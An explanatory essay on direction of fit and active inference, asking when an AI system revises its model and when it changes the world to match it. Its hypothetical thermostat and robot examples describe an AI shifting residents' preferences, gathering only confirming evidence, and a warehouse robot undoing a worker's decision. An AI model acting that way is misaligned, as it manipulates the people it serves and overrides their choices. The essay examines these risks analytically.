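# AI systems that change the world to fit their model instead of revising the model

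## Two ways to close a gap between a model and the world

A thermometer and a thermostat correct a mismatch with the temperature of a room in opposite ways. When the room cools, the liquid in the thermometer drops until the reading matches the room, whereas a thermostat set to 20 °C switches on the heating until the room matches the setting.

Many AI systems learn a model of their surroundings, including the people who use them, and act on those surroundings by recommending, answering, forecasting or moving things. When the model and the world disagree, such a system can either revise the model or change the world to match it. People often want it to change the world, as when a heating system warms a cold room instead of just reporting the temperature. Changing the world becomes a concern when the model was wrong to begin with, or when the system changes people's habits or wishes.

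### Direction of fit

Philosophers call the difference between the two instruments *direction of fit*. The standard illustration comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. The two lists end up identical. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975), John Searle compared how each man would correct a mistake. If the detective wrote "bacon" when the man bought pork chops, he can fix the error by changing the word, but a shopper who brought home the wrong meat can't fix his by editing his list.

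Laitinen points out in *Against representations with two directions of fit* that Anscombe never used the phrase "direction of fit". The idea also applies to things other than lists. A car's speed indicator has to match the car's speed, while cars have to comply with a speed-limit sign. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes how the idea is usually applied to minds. Beliefs have to conform to the world and are false when they don't, while desires require the world to conform to them and are unsatisfied when it doesn't.

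Turning this distinction into a test is hard. The philosopher Michael Smith proposed that a belief tends to disappear when a person perceives the contrary, while a desire tends to survive and push the person to bring about what they want. In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) describe two cases that are difficult for this test. Fred is sure that it will not rain, and he remains sure even after he sees enormous black clouds and agrees that it looks like rain. His belief persists the way a desire is supposed to. Sue roots for a football team until it starts losing, so her desire gives way to bad news as a belief is supposed to.

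Sobel and Copp were attacking a theory of what beliefs and desires *are*. Something weaker is enough for a machine, because engineers can record whether the stored numbers changed or the surroundings did. But Fred's case applies to machines too. A model that doesn't change when the data contradict it may be working as a goal, or it may just be a belief that the system fails to revise. To tell which, one also has to look at what the system does to the world.

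According to some theories of the brain, a single representation can serve as both a belief and a desire. Active inference explains perception and action alike as ways of reducing one quantity, free energy, and treats a goal as a kind of prediction. Yon, Heyes and Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (2020), objected that a single state cannot record that a person's hand is now resting at their side and also express the wish that it were holding a mug. Laitinen gives the objection a logical form. Suppose that a list includes bananas and the basket has none. If the mismatch requires both to change, one person strikes bananas off the list while another puts bananas in the basket, and the list and the basket still don't match. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, argues instead that active inference can do without the split between belief and desire, because desire is itself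 a layered inference that starts from the agent's emotional state.

Whichever theory of the brain is right, something has to determine whether an agent revises a prediction or acts to make it true. Shea (2013) raised this problem for predictive theories in *Perception vs Action*. An agent can eliminate an error in a belief-like prediction by revising the prediction, but an error in a goal-like prediction remains until the agent acts. An animal with low blood sugar, for example, gains nothing by predicting a lower level. Shea asked what makes one prediction belief-like and another goal-like. The same question applies to any learned system that can both update its model and act.

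### The basic terms

A *world model* is a system's internal representation of how its surroundings work, which it uses to predict what will happen. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an approximation of the environment's transition function, which gives the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. If a door opens with probability 0.9 when a robot pushes it, and the robot's model gives a probability of 0.85, the model is off by 0.05.

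Nobody has to build such a model on purpose. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent which does well enough on a wide range of multi-step goals must encode one in its policy, the rule that maps situations and goals to actions. If the agent reaches at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the best possible success rate on goals with up to $n$ successive steps, its policy pins down every transition probability $P$ to within

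$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For the door, with $\delta = 0.1$ and $n = 101$, that comes to about 0.045. The proof assumes a finite, fully observed environment whose rules stay the same. An agent that pursues only the immediate result of its next action is an exception, since its policy need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. Still, a system with no component labelled "world model" may have one.

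A system's *model class* is the set of all world models it can represent. A program that can only draw straight lines can find the best line for a year of daily temperatures, but that line can't follow their seasonal rise and fall. The program's model is *misspecified*, meaning that its class does not contain the true process, so no amount of data will make it exactly right. *Prediction error* is the difference between what a model predicted and what happened. If the forecast is 18 degrees and the day reaches 15, the error is 3 degrees.

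*Supervised learning* trains a model on examples labelled with the right answers, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog", and adjusts the model to reduce its error. *Reinforcement learning* trains a system that acts and receives a numerical reward, such as a program learning a video game from its score, and adjusts the system to collect more reward. In the textbook picture of supervised learning, the data are fixed, so only the model can change. Reinforcement learning is built on the assumption that the system's actions affect what happens next.

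Finally, the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far a model's probabilities $q$ are from the actual ones $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}[p \,\|\, q] = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The divergence between a model and the world is zero only when the two agree. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 90% of the time and a model gives heads 50%. The divergence is 0.53 bits. Revising the model to 90% brings it to zero, but so does hammering the coin flat until it lands heads half the time, and the formula does not distinguish between the two changes.

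*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) builds a general account of agents on this symmetry. Its agent reduces the KL divergence between the actual distribution of its inputs and internal variables and a target distribution, which serves as both its model and its preferences. The agent can do this by changing its internal variables through perception or its inputs through action. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so it describes what such an objective favours but doesn't show what any trained system does.

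### What "fixed model" can mean

An agent with a fixed model has only the world left to change. But people use "fixed" for three quite different situations.

The model may be a goal written as a prediction. Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, showed that any utility function $u(x)$, at least over finitely many states of the world, can be rewritten as a probability distribution proportional to $2^{\alpha u(x)}$, with $\alpha$ any positive number. Maximising expected utility is then equivalent to minimising the expected number of bits needed to describe the world in a code designed for that distribution. In his example, a model that gives high probability to a finished house needs many bits to describe a pile of lumber, and building the house reduces that number. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* uses a similar conversion for active inference.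 With its sharpness parameter set to 1, outcomes worth 0 and 2 become "expectations" of 12% and 88%. These figures are not meant as forecasts, and revising them to fit the facts would amount to giving up the goal, just as a thermostat that reset its target to the current temperature would stop heating.

A system with a limited model class can revise its model as far as possible and still not match the world. Suppose that the coin model cannot represent any probability of heads above 70%. Its best revision is still 0.17 bits away from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and only changing the coin can close the remaining gap. Hafner and colleagues conclude that an agent with their objective settles into a niche where it encounters inputs in proportion to how well its model class can learn to predict them. It avoids inputs that the class can never predict, so a richer class gives it a larger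 niche.

The model may also learn more slowly than the system can change the world. For example, a warehouse robot's map might update only overnight. If the robot finds a crate where the map shows clear floor, it can push the crate aside in ten seconds. By the time the update runs, the floor is clear and the map needs no correction. If a worker had put the crate there for a reason, the robot has undone a human decision and removed the evidence that the update would have used to correct the map.

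These cases need different fixes. A richer model class will not correct a badly chosen goal, and a program that can only fit straight lines does not benefit from more frequent updates.

### Four behaviours that look alike

A more advanced home thermostat might learn from the residents and be scored on how few errors it makes and how few complaints it receives. It could improve its score in four ways.

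The system might heat the house to the 20 degrees the residents asked for. This is ordinary goal pursuit. Changing the world to match a setting is fine as long as the residents want that setting.

The controller might make the house easier to predict. The glass-roofed extension warms and cools as clouds pass, so the controller keeps its blinds down all day, though nobody asked for that. Wentworth's mathematics shows why this differs from matching a model. The average number of bits needed to describe the world in a model's code is the sum of the world's own randomness (its entropy) and the KL divergence between world and model. An agent can lower the total by reducing either one. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time and the model has this exactly right, the divergence is zero and each toss takes 0.47 bits on average to describe. Replacing it with a two-headed coin lowers the average to 0.15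 bits, even though the model is now less accurate, with a divergence of 0.15 bits. The swap improves a score based on average surprise but worsens one based on divergence, so it matters which score the designer chose.

The controller might also gather only evidence that confirms a wrong model. Say it has learned, from one bad week, that the residents are uncomfortable below 21 degrees. It then never lets the house get cooler than that, so it never records them being comfortable at 18, and its predictions keep coming true. The controller has changed the sample of behaviour it observes, not the residents themselves.

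Or it might change the people so that they are easier to satisfy. It keeps every room at 23 degrees all winter, the residents get used to the warmth, and by spring they all find 19 degrees cold and agree on one temperature. This is a *preference shift*, a change in what a person wants, not just in what they are shown or choose. If the residents had instead stopped touching the dial because they found it did nothing, their choices would have changed without any change in what they wanted.

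Fewer logged errors and complaints are compatible with all four. Telling them apart requires finding out whether anybody wanted the steadier rooms kept steady, how the residents feel on a trial day at 18 degrees, and what they preferred before the controller was installed.

### Evidence that a system prefers acting to revising

"Prefers" here describes a pattern of choices and does not imply that the system experiences anything. A system shows this preference if it can either revise its model or change the world, and it changes the world even when revising its model would serve its users better. An ordinary thermostat cannot show the preference because it cannot revise its setting. A model that its developers froze before release cannot show it either, however much it alters its surroundings. The warehouse robot would show it if it could correct its map on the spot but pushed the crate anyway,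 even though the workers wanted the crate left alone.

An experiment on the heating controller would have to give it both a revisable estimate of what the residents like and enough influence to change what they like, then vary how difficult each route is. If the controller starts revising its estimate as soon as that becomes easy, it was only saving effort. It is a genuine case of the problem if it keeps changing the residents' preferences when both routes are equally easy, and leaves the residents worse off. Showing that they are worse off is hard, because residents who have come to want 23 degrees will report that they are content at 23. The experimenter therefore needs a record of their wishes from before the controller had any influence, and a reason to treat those wishes as the better standard, since people sometimes change their minds for good reasons.

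It is easier to show that a system has an incentive to change people than to show that it will do so. One can often calculate from the objective and a description of the environment that changing people would raise the score. Whether training finds that strategy depends on what the system tries during training, how far ahead training gives weight to consequences, and how much influence the system has. For example, a controller's score might rise if residents acclimatised to a warmer house, but training may never find this strategy if the controller doesn't keep the house warm long enough for them to adapt.

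## How active inference puts perception and action under one objective

Active inference grew out of the *free energy principle*, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's account of how living things stay alive in changing surroundings. An animal can survive only in a narrow range of conditions, so it has to avoid conditions that are unusual for its kind. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a fish, which is typically in water and dies if it stays out for long. The theory measures how unusual an observation $o$ is by its *surprise*, $-\ln p(o)$, where $p(o)$ is the probability of that observation under the agent's model. An observation with probability 1 has a surprise of 0, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprise of about 4.6.

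In active inference, "surprise" covers what is undesirable as well as what is unexpected, and has little to do with the feeling of surprise (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024, *Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction*). A person with a body temperature of 35 °C counts as "surprised" even if they have watched the thermometer fall all night and expect the reading.

### Free energy as an upper bound on surprise

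An agent usually cannot calculate surprise, because observations have hidden causes. A reading of 39 °C might come from a fever, a hot bath or a faulty thermometer, and the agent would have to add up the probability of that reading over every possible cause. With many causes the sum is too large to compute. Variational free energy is a substitute that the agent can compute from two ingredients. One is its *generative model* $p(o,s)$, the joint probability of each observation $o$ and hidden state $s$. The other is its current belief $q(s)$, which here just means the probabilities it assigns to the hidden states. Free energy is the average

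$$F = \mathbb{E}_{q(s)}\big[\ln q(s) - \ln p(o,s)\big].$$

Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022), in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action*, show in one line why $F$ can never be smaller than the surprise. Multiply and divide by $q(s)$ inside the sum over causes:

$$-\ln p(o) = -\ln \sum_s q(s)\,\frac{p(o,s)}{q(s)} \;\le\; -\sum_s q(s)\,\ln \frac{p(o,s)}{q(s)} = F.$$

The inequality (Jensen's) holds because the curve of $-\ln$ bends upwards, so the value at an average is never more than the average of the values. Writing $p(o,s)$ as $p(s \mid o)\,p(o)$ then gives the exact size of the gap:

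$$F = \mathrm{KL}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s \mid o)\big] - \ln p(o).$$

The KL divergence, now in natural logarithms instead of bits, measures how far the agent's belief is from the one Bayes' rule would give. Perception changes $q$ and can shrink this term to zero, but it can't change the surprise, which depends only on the observation and the model. If the model is fixed, the agent can lower the surprise only by obtaining a different observation.

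A second way of splitting the same quantity, which McGregor, Baltieri and Buckley (2015), in *A Minimal Active Inference Agent*, use for action, shows where behaviour enters:

$$F = \mathrm{KL}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q(s)}\big[\ln p(o(a) \mid s)\big].$$

The action $a$ affects $F$ only through the observation it produces. If the agent holds its belief constant, it lowers $F$ by acting so that it observes what that belief predicts.

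### A fever in numbers

Suppose that an agent expects its body temperature to be 37 °C and a thermometer reads 39. Both the expectation and the thermometer have bell-shaped (Gaussian) errors. *Precision* is the reciprocal of the variance, so a precise source is one with little scatter. Give the thermometer a precision of 1 and the expectation, or prior, a precision of 4. For an estimate $\mu$ of the true temperature, and with constants dropped,

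$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1\cdot(39-\mu)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4\cdot(\mu-37)^2.$$

If the agent starts with an estimate of 37, $F$ is 2. The best estimate is the precision-weighted average, $(1\cdot 39 + 4\cdot 37)/5 = 37.4$, which lowers $F$ to $1.28 + 0.32 = 1.6$. This equals the surprise of the reading itself (again without constants), so perception has closed the gap between $F$ and surprise and cannot lower $F$ any further.

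A cold shower that brings the reading to 38 lowers $F$ to 0.4, and at 37 it reaches 0. Revising the prior from 37 to 39 also brings $F$ to 0, without any shower. The choice is the same as between hammering a bent coin flat and correcting the model of the coin. Only cooling helps the body, since, as Bruineberg, Kiverstein and Rietveld (2016) observe in *The anticipating brain is not a scientist*, a person at 39.8 °C who simply came to expect 39.8 would not survive for long. The formula for $F$ still allows that solution. Evolution rules it out in an animal, and the programmer rules it out in a simulation by holding the prior at 37. Buckley and colleagues accordingly describe such expectations as encoding the organism's desires, and they note the implicit assumption that those desires are good for its survival.

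### Why an agent has to discount its senses in order to move

Swapping the two precisions moves the best estimate from 37.4 to 38.6 but leaves $F$ at 1.6. The two agents have the same score, although only the one that trusts its thermometer has largely accepted that it is feverish.

The weights matter more for goals that an agent takes up and drops, such as reaching for a mug, than for predictions that no evidence can revise, like the 37 degrees above. On the active inference account, the agent predicts that its hand is already at the mug, and reflexes move the hand until this is true. At first, the senses contradict the prediction. Suppose that the mug is 30 cm away and that the agent adopts each new estimate of its hand's position as its next prediction. If the senses have four times the precision of the prediction, three updates reduce the prediction from 30 cm to 6, 1.2 and then 0.24,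 and the goal has almost disappeared before the arm starts to move. With the weights reversed, the prediction falls only to 24, 19.2 and then 15.4 cm, which gives the muscles time to act. To move, the agent must therefore give less weight to the evidence that it has not moved yet.

Yon and colleagues object that precision in these models is zero-sum. Extra weight on a prediction means less weight on the evidence against it, so an agent fulfilling a prediction should be partly blind to its own progress. But when something knocks a person's arm during a reach, they see it and correct course. *Active inference and speech motor control* takes up the same difficulty for the movements of speech. Yon and colleagues allow that some levels of the brain's hierarchy might mix the two roles, but they object to the idea that every level does.

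### Scoring plans by expected free energy

Variational free energy compares a belief with an observation that has already arrived. To choose between plans, an agent needs a score for observations that have not. Active inference uses expected free energy, which for a plan $\pi$ (active inference calls a plan a *policy*) has the form

$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}\big[q(s \mid \pi)\,\|\,P^*(s)\big]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(s \mid \pi)}\big[H[p(o \mid s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}.$$

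Here $q(s \mid \pi)$ is the agent's forecast of where the plan leads and $P^*(s)$ is its prior preference, written over states for simplicity. Risk is the distance between the two. Ambiguity is the average entropy $H$ of the observations once the state is known, which measures how noisy the agent's observations will be in the states it reaches.

For example, a robot's preference for being docked at a charger might be encoded as a 0.9 probability of being docked. Route A docks it 80% of the time, but the sensor there is faulty and reads "docked" half the time whether or not the robot is docked. Route B docks it only 50% of the time, but the sensor there is perfect. Route A has a risk of 0.04 and an ambiguity of 0.69, for a total of 0.74 after rounding. Route B has a risk of 0.51 and no ambiguity, for a total of 0.51. The robot chooses Route B because its total is lower, even though it is less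 likely to dock there, because the sensor will show reliably whether it has docked.

Other versions of expected free energy arrange the terms differently. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026) splits the score into how undesirable the plan's expected observations are and how much information they should give about the hidden states and the model's parameters. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) counts four formulations in the literature and takes up the problem of deriving them all from one definition.

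Despite its name, expected free energy is not simply variational free energy averaged over the future. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) points out that variational free energy is a bound on surprise and expected free energy isn't. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) identifies two sets of corrections that variational free energy needs before it yields expected free energy. One rewards gathering information, and the other turns inference about what will happen into a choice of what to do. In three grid-world environments, planning with both outperformed planning with only one. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten and van de Laar, 2026) adds the information-seeking part to the generative model as extra priors. Minimising variational free energy then means minimising the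 expected cost of plans plus a complexity term. Perception and planning can therefore share an objective, but only if the modeller adds terms that perception does not need.

Someone also has to supply the preferences. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, argue that goals do not emerge from minimising free energy alone, and that writing down $P^*$ amounts to designing a reward function. They tested four ways of writing it, each with ten simulated agents that had to cross a nine-tile grid from one corner to the opposite one. When $P^*$ named a target tile for every step, all ten agents reached the corner in every episode from the eighth onwards. When it described only the final goal, the success rate rose, dropped sharply around episode 50, and then stayed at 60% or more in most episodes. But the agents with a target for every step learned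 a poorer model of how the grid worked, while those with only a final goal eventually found all six routes.

The drop occurred because the agents had begun to score some failing plans above successful ones. They had hardly tried the failing plans and did not know where they led. If $P^*$ puts 92% on the goal tile and 1% on each of the other eight, a plan that is certain to end on a wrong tile has a risk of 4.6. A plan that, as far as the agent knows, is equally likely to end on any tile has a risk of only 1.9. Low risk can therefore mean either that a plan works or that the agent does not know where it leads. Torresan and colleagues see a benefit in this, since trying such plans would teach the agent where they lead.

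### The dark room

It seems that an agent whose only aim is to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there. Sun and Firestone pressed this old objection in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020) against *predictive processing*, the family of brain theories that includes active inference. Appealing to hunger doesn't answer the objection, because hunger in a dark room is easy to forecast. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein: "predicting hunger is not the same as being motivated by it". The ambiguity term doesn't answer it either, because a pitch-dark room produces the same observation every time and so has zero ambiguity.

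The standard reply uses prior preferences. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes surprise as such from surprise relative to a particular model. Most animals' models give a low probability to sitting in the dark, though *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* notes that a bat's might not. In the fever example, a thermometer stuck at 39 is completely predictable, but $F$ stays at 1.6 as long as the prior stays at 37.

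The agent leaves the dark room only because its prior is fixed. If it updated its expectations about where it spends its time, then after enough hours in the dark it would expect darkness and have no reason to leave.

*Curious Inferences*, by Seth, Millidge and colleagues, gives a different answer. An agent that minimises free energy over a long future needs to know its surroundings, so expected free energy rewards it for exploring now, even if that increases prediction error in the short run. This is a good answer for an agent with plenty to learn, but once the agent knows its surroundings, no plan will yield further information, and it must again choose by its preferences. Sun and Firestone's rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, gives human examples. People replay a favourite song they know by heart, and a terminally ill patient finally takes a long-planned trip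 with little future left to predict.

### Whether preferences are beliefs

Sun and Firestone's main worry is that the standard reply explains too much. On that reply, people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will, and give to charity because they predict that they will do good deeds. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner explained why people talk to themselves by saying that they find it reinforcing, and Noam Chomsky answered that "reinforcing" then explains nothing. Sun and Firestone think that explanations based on self-prediction have the same problem, because they are either false, if people don't really have all these predictions about themselves, or true of any behaviour.

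Critics also ask why a thirsty agent would drink when it could just stop predicting that it drinks. People on a religious fast or a hunger strike do seem to revise that prediction, so it doesn't seem to be fixed. Treating it as fixed, with an exception for every such case, would turn it into a description of behaviour after the fact.

In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue that precision determines, case by case, whether an agent revises a prediction or acts to fulfil it. A hunger striker has temporarily given more precision to a political expectation than to bodily ones. A child who sees herself as brilliant at maths, and then finds that she isn't, turns something goal-like into something belief-like. A bias towards optimistic predictions drives agents out of dark rooms, and experience keeps those predictions realistic. The authors write that, on this account, there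 is "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or ...".

Sun and Firestone say the word "optimistic" brings desires back in, since being optimistic means predicting what one wants. A solitary ascetic and a party-goer would make different optimistic predictions about the same evening. Some defenders of the free energy principle also object to using the word for wishful thinking. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* notes that an agent that seeks out dark rooms would then count as equally "optimistic" for sitting in one. The paper keeps the idea of an optimism bias but redefines it, and uses the new definition to explain why an agent leaves the room. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, look for desire in "first priors", predictions that take priority over others in the hierarchy.

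Pessimistic predictions are harder to treat as goals. A man on his way to a party predicts that he will drink too much, so he brings less cash and asks his friends to keep an eye on him. If predictions worked as goals, this one should make him drink more, and his friends, who now expect it too, should encourage him. Yon and colleagues add a clinical case. People with addictions can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel a strong compulsion to take it, which is difficult to describe if one kind of state covers both expecting and wanting.

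The formula for expected free energy can describe the man at the party because it contains two distributions. His forecast of a drunken evening belongs in $q(s \mid \pi)$, which he learned from experience, and his wish for a sober one belongs in $P^*$, which experience does not revise. This is the distinction between belief and desire in mathematical notation, so Sun and Firestone, and Yon and colleagues, are right on this point about planning agents. Friston's own papers differ on whether to call preferences beliefs. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), with Friston among the co-authors, write in *Active Inference* that the theory "explicitly preserves" the classical structure, with beliefs in the agent's updated probabilities for hidden states and desires in its prior preferences. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) describes preferred outcomes as prior beliefs. Preferences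 do have the mathematical form of beliefs, but they lack what makes a belief useful, which is that it changes when the evidence does.

### What the shared objective predicts

On a deflationary reading, the symmetry between perception and action is a property of the equations and implies nothing about what any particular creature or machine will do. McGregor and colleagues built about the simplest agent possible, with a one-bit sensor and a one-bit motor in a ring-shaped world. They stressed that their equations describe any two systems that influence each other, and that it is the researcher who describes one of them as having beliefs and intentions. They propose the word "expectance" for a state that could turn out to be either a belief or an intention. If an agent "expects" its arm to move and the arm is partly blocked, the arm may end up partly moved and the expectance partly revised.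 Bruineberg and colleagues also doubt that "inference" in its normal sense fits a bacterium, to which the principle is also supposed to apply. If the brain is a scientist at all, they say, it is a crooked one that decides beforehand that the result will be "I am alive" and manipulates the experiment until it gets that result.

In *Predictive Processing*, an unpublished letter from 2020, Klein makes the related complaint that capturing a phenomenon in precise mathematics does not show that one has found its mechanism. Wentworth's conversion adds to the difficulty because it can turn any utility function over finitely many states into a probability distribution, so a researcher can describe almost any consistent pursuit of a goal as fulfilling an expectation.

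Seth and colleagues accept part of this. They call the free energy principle a framework, not a testable hypothesis, and say the tests apply to the specific models people build with it, such as models of how the eyes move to gather information. Van de Cruys and colleagues go further, arguing that once a researcher has specified an organism's body, niche and initial expectations, everything else must follow from minimising long-term prediction error, including when the organism will act and when it will update its model. Sun and Firestone reply that neither group says what result would lower its confidence in the theory.

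Van de Cruys and colleagues' claim is plausible for a fully specified model, but the predictions then come mostly from how the model is specified. The feverish agent minimises $F$ whether its prior is fixed at 37 °C or updates quickly, but it takes a cold shower in the first case and gets used to the fever and stays in bed in the second.

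## What decides whether the agent learns or changes its surroundings

Most systems fall between having a prior that never changes and having one that updates immediately. They can revise their model somewhat and change the world somewhat, and how much they do of each depends on how hard each change is.

Suppose that a model and the world differ by an amount $g$. An agent can close the gap by moving the world by $x$ and the model by $y$, at costs that grow with the square of each movement. It chooses $x$ and $y$ to minimise

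$$(g-x-y)^2 + ax^2 + by^2,$$

where $a$ sets the cost of changing the world and $b$ the cost of changing the model. Writing $r$ for the gap that remains, $g-x-y$, and setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$x=\frac{r}{a},\qquad y=\frac{r}{b},\qquad r=\frac{g}{1+1/a+1/b}.$$

With $g=10$, $a=0.1$ and $b=0.9$, the agent moves the world by about 8.3 and its model by about 0.9, leaving a gap of about 0.8. Swapping the values of $a$ and $b$ swaps the two movements, though the agent's goal is still to shrink the gap.

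The shape of the penalties for changing the world and the model also matters. If each penalty grows with the square of the change, the first small step in either direction adds almost no penalty, so the agent always does some of both. If the penalties are proportional to the size of the change, as in $0.1x + 0.9y$ for a change of $x$ to the world and $y$ to the model, the agent moves the world by 9.95 and leaves the model alone. Even a slight difference between proportional penalties leads the agent to make only the change with the lower penalty.

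The agent responds only to burdens that its objective includes. Suppose changing the world also places a burden of $2x^2$ on bystanders. If the designer leaves this out of the objective, the world still moves 8.3. If the designer includes it, $a$ rises to 2.1, and the world moves 1.8 while the model moves 4.3.

### Niche construction in biology

Living things face the same trade-off. Earthworms, for example, change the structure and chemistry of the soil they live in. Biologists call this *niche construction*, meaning that an organism changes its surroundings so that they suit it better. Constant, Ramstead and colleagues (2018), in *A variational approach to niche construction*, use a broader definition that covers all changes, including harmful ones.

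Critics object to that breadth, arguing that natural selection systematically retains traits that help an organism reproduce, while an altered environment can just as well make reproduction harder. Richard Dawkins accepted that a beaver's dam can help the beaver's own descendants and so favour the genes behind dam-building, but he regarded the dam's effects on other species as by-products. An AI system may likewise have changed its surroundings in ways that did not improve its score.

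Lee, Flack and Krakauer (2023), in *Outsourcing Memory Through Niche Construction*, worked out when an organism does better by steadying its environment. In their model, the environment favours either left or right and flips about once every $\tau_E$ steps, while the organism keeps a running average of noisy readings. A long memory smooths out the noise but is out of date after each flip. The best memory length grows only with the square root of $\tau_E$, so if the environment becomes four times as stable, the organism should remember for about twice as long.

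They then let some organisms slow the flipping down, and added up everything an organism pays:

$$\mathcal{D} = \bar{D} + \mu H + \chi G + \beta C.$$

Here $\bar{D}$ is the average KL divergence between the environment and the organism's behaviour, $H$ is the cost of encoding many changing states, $G$ is the cost of slowing the environment, and $C$ is the cost of precise senses. The Greek letters are the weights on these costs. For a memory lasting $\tau_m$ steps, $H$ is $\log_2(1+1/\tau_m)$, which is 1 bit for a memory of one step and 0.14 bits for a memory of ten. A slower environment makes a longer memory worthwhile, which reduces $H$. Organisms that stabilise the environment therefore tend to beat those that destabilise it when $\mu$ is high, and to lose when $\chi$ is high.

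The two-cost formula leaves out competition from free riders. A calmer environment benefits every organism in it, but only the stabilisers spend resources on keeping it calm, so free riders can displace them. Lee and colleagues conclude that stabilising is competitive only if the stabiliser can keep the benefit to itself, as an animal does when it hides its food stores.

People also change their surroundings to save mental work. *Extended active inference* (Constant, Clark and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of sticking a note on the front door as a reminder to buy milk. Few people would call this a failure to learn, since the note takes less effort than improving one's memory and harms no one.

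### A simulated path through a grid

An agent can end up changing the world more than its model just because the world changes faster, even if the agent never compares how hard each is to change. Suppose that at every step the world moves by 9% of the remaining gap between them and the model by 1%. By the time the gap has closed, the world has covered nine tenths of it.

In 2018 Bruineberg, Friston and three co-authors simulated a process of this kind in *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*. Desire paths inspired the simulation. These form when people cut the corner in a park and wear away the grass, leaving a visible track that attracts more people.

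The simulated agent lives on an 8 × 8 grid. Each square has some probability of appearing open or closed, and the agent can see the state of only the square it is on. It starts in the bottom left corner, its goal is the top left corner, and it has a strong prior preference against closed squares. It can plan only one move ahead. A trial lasts 16 moves, and what the agent has learned carries over to the next trial.

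The agent's beliefs about each square consist of two counts, one for "open" and one for "closed", and each visit adds 1 to the count for the state the agent observes. The counts it starts with determine how fast it learns. If both start at 1/8, seeing the square closed once raises its estimate that the square is closed from 50% to 90%. If both start at 2, the estimate rises only to 60%.

The researchers gave the environment counts as well. These set the actual chance that a square will appear open, and each visit adds 1 to the "open" count, as if the agent were treading down grass. If a square starts with a closed count of 1 and an open count of 0, it appears open half the time after one visit. If the closed count starts at 16, it appears open about 6% of the time. Bruineberg and his co-authors describe the environment as "learning" about the agent because its update rule has the same form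 as the agent's, but this is a figure of speech, since the squares don't predict anything.

If the agent is malleable and the world rigid, the result is ordinary learning. If the agent is rigid and the world malleable, the result is niche construction. The simulations tested combinations of fast and slow rates:

| | World changes easily (count 1) | World resists change (count 16) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent learns fast (count 1/8)** | Learns the existing open route. Its early crossings also open a shortcut, but it never goes back to find out. | Learns the existing open route and keeps to it. |
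| **Agent learns slowly (count 2)** | Keeps heading straight for the goal and wears an open path, without knowing that it has done so. | Has not learned an open route after four trials. |

The fast learner misses its own shortcut because one visit convinces it that the squares are closed, so it stays away and never sees that they have changed. The slow learner gets its path by ignoring the evidence that the squares are closed until that evidence changes. In a world that does not change, slow learning is a handicap. After enough trials the slow learner concludes that the way is closed, tries a parallel route, finds that closed too, and then stays where it is.

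Bruineberg and his co-authors compare an agent to a crooked scientist only if it has preferences, since an agent without any would investigate honestly. The grid agent behaves in both ways. It can revise its map of the squares but not its expectation of reaching the goal, and it follows its path by acting on that expectation.

The researchers then tracked free energy over 32 trials. The fast learner in the rigid world, which learned a reliable route and followed it, had the lowest free energy. The same agent did worse in the malleable world, with a sharp setback early on, because it was altering the world it was trying to predict and its map kept going out of date. The slow learner improved gradually in the malleable world as its path formed, but remained mildly surprised throughout in the rigid world. In this simulation, changing the world was not the best way to minimise free energy, even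 though the agent that most clearly changed it got a usable path.

The paper gives the slow agent's starting count as 2 in some places and 4 in others, and the rigid environment's as 16 or 1,024, so the overall pattern is more trustworthy than any single figure. The slow agent's behavior also doesn't show a preference for acting over revising, because the researchers set its learning rate and deliberately gave it no information about its effect on the squares. With that information, they write, it could have planned a route and then carved it out, but the shortcut would have been built in from the start.

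They also suggest, but did not simulate, that if an agent's surroundings consist of other agents, a stubborn one may carry on despite evidence against its beliefs, and the more flexible ones will adapt to it. An AI system whose model updates once a year, used by people who change their habits within a week, would be in the stubborn agent's position even if nobody had designed it to influence them.

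### One target for model and preferences

The grid agent stores its map and its goal separately, and experience changes only the map. In the framework of Hafner and colleagues, called *Action Perception Divergence*, a single target serves as both. The agent minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[p_\phi(x,z)\,\|\,\tau(x,z)\big],$$

where $x$ stands for the agent's inputs, $z$ for its internal variables such as beliefs, $\phi$ for everything the agent can adjust, and $\tau$ for the target. If the agent has no influence over its inputs, this is ordinary statistical inference with $\tau$ as the model. The same $\tau$ starts to work as a preference once the agent can act.

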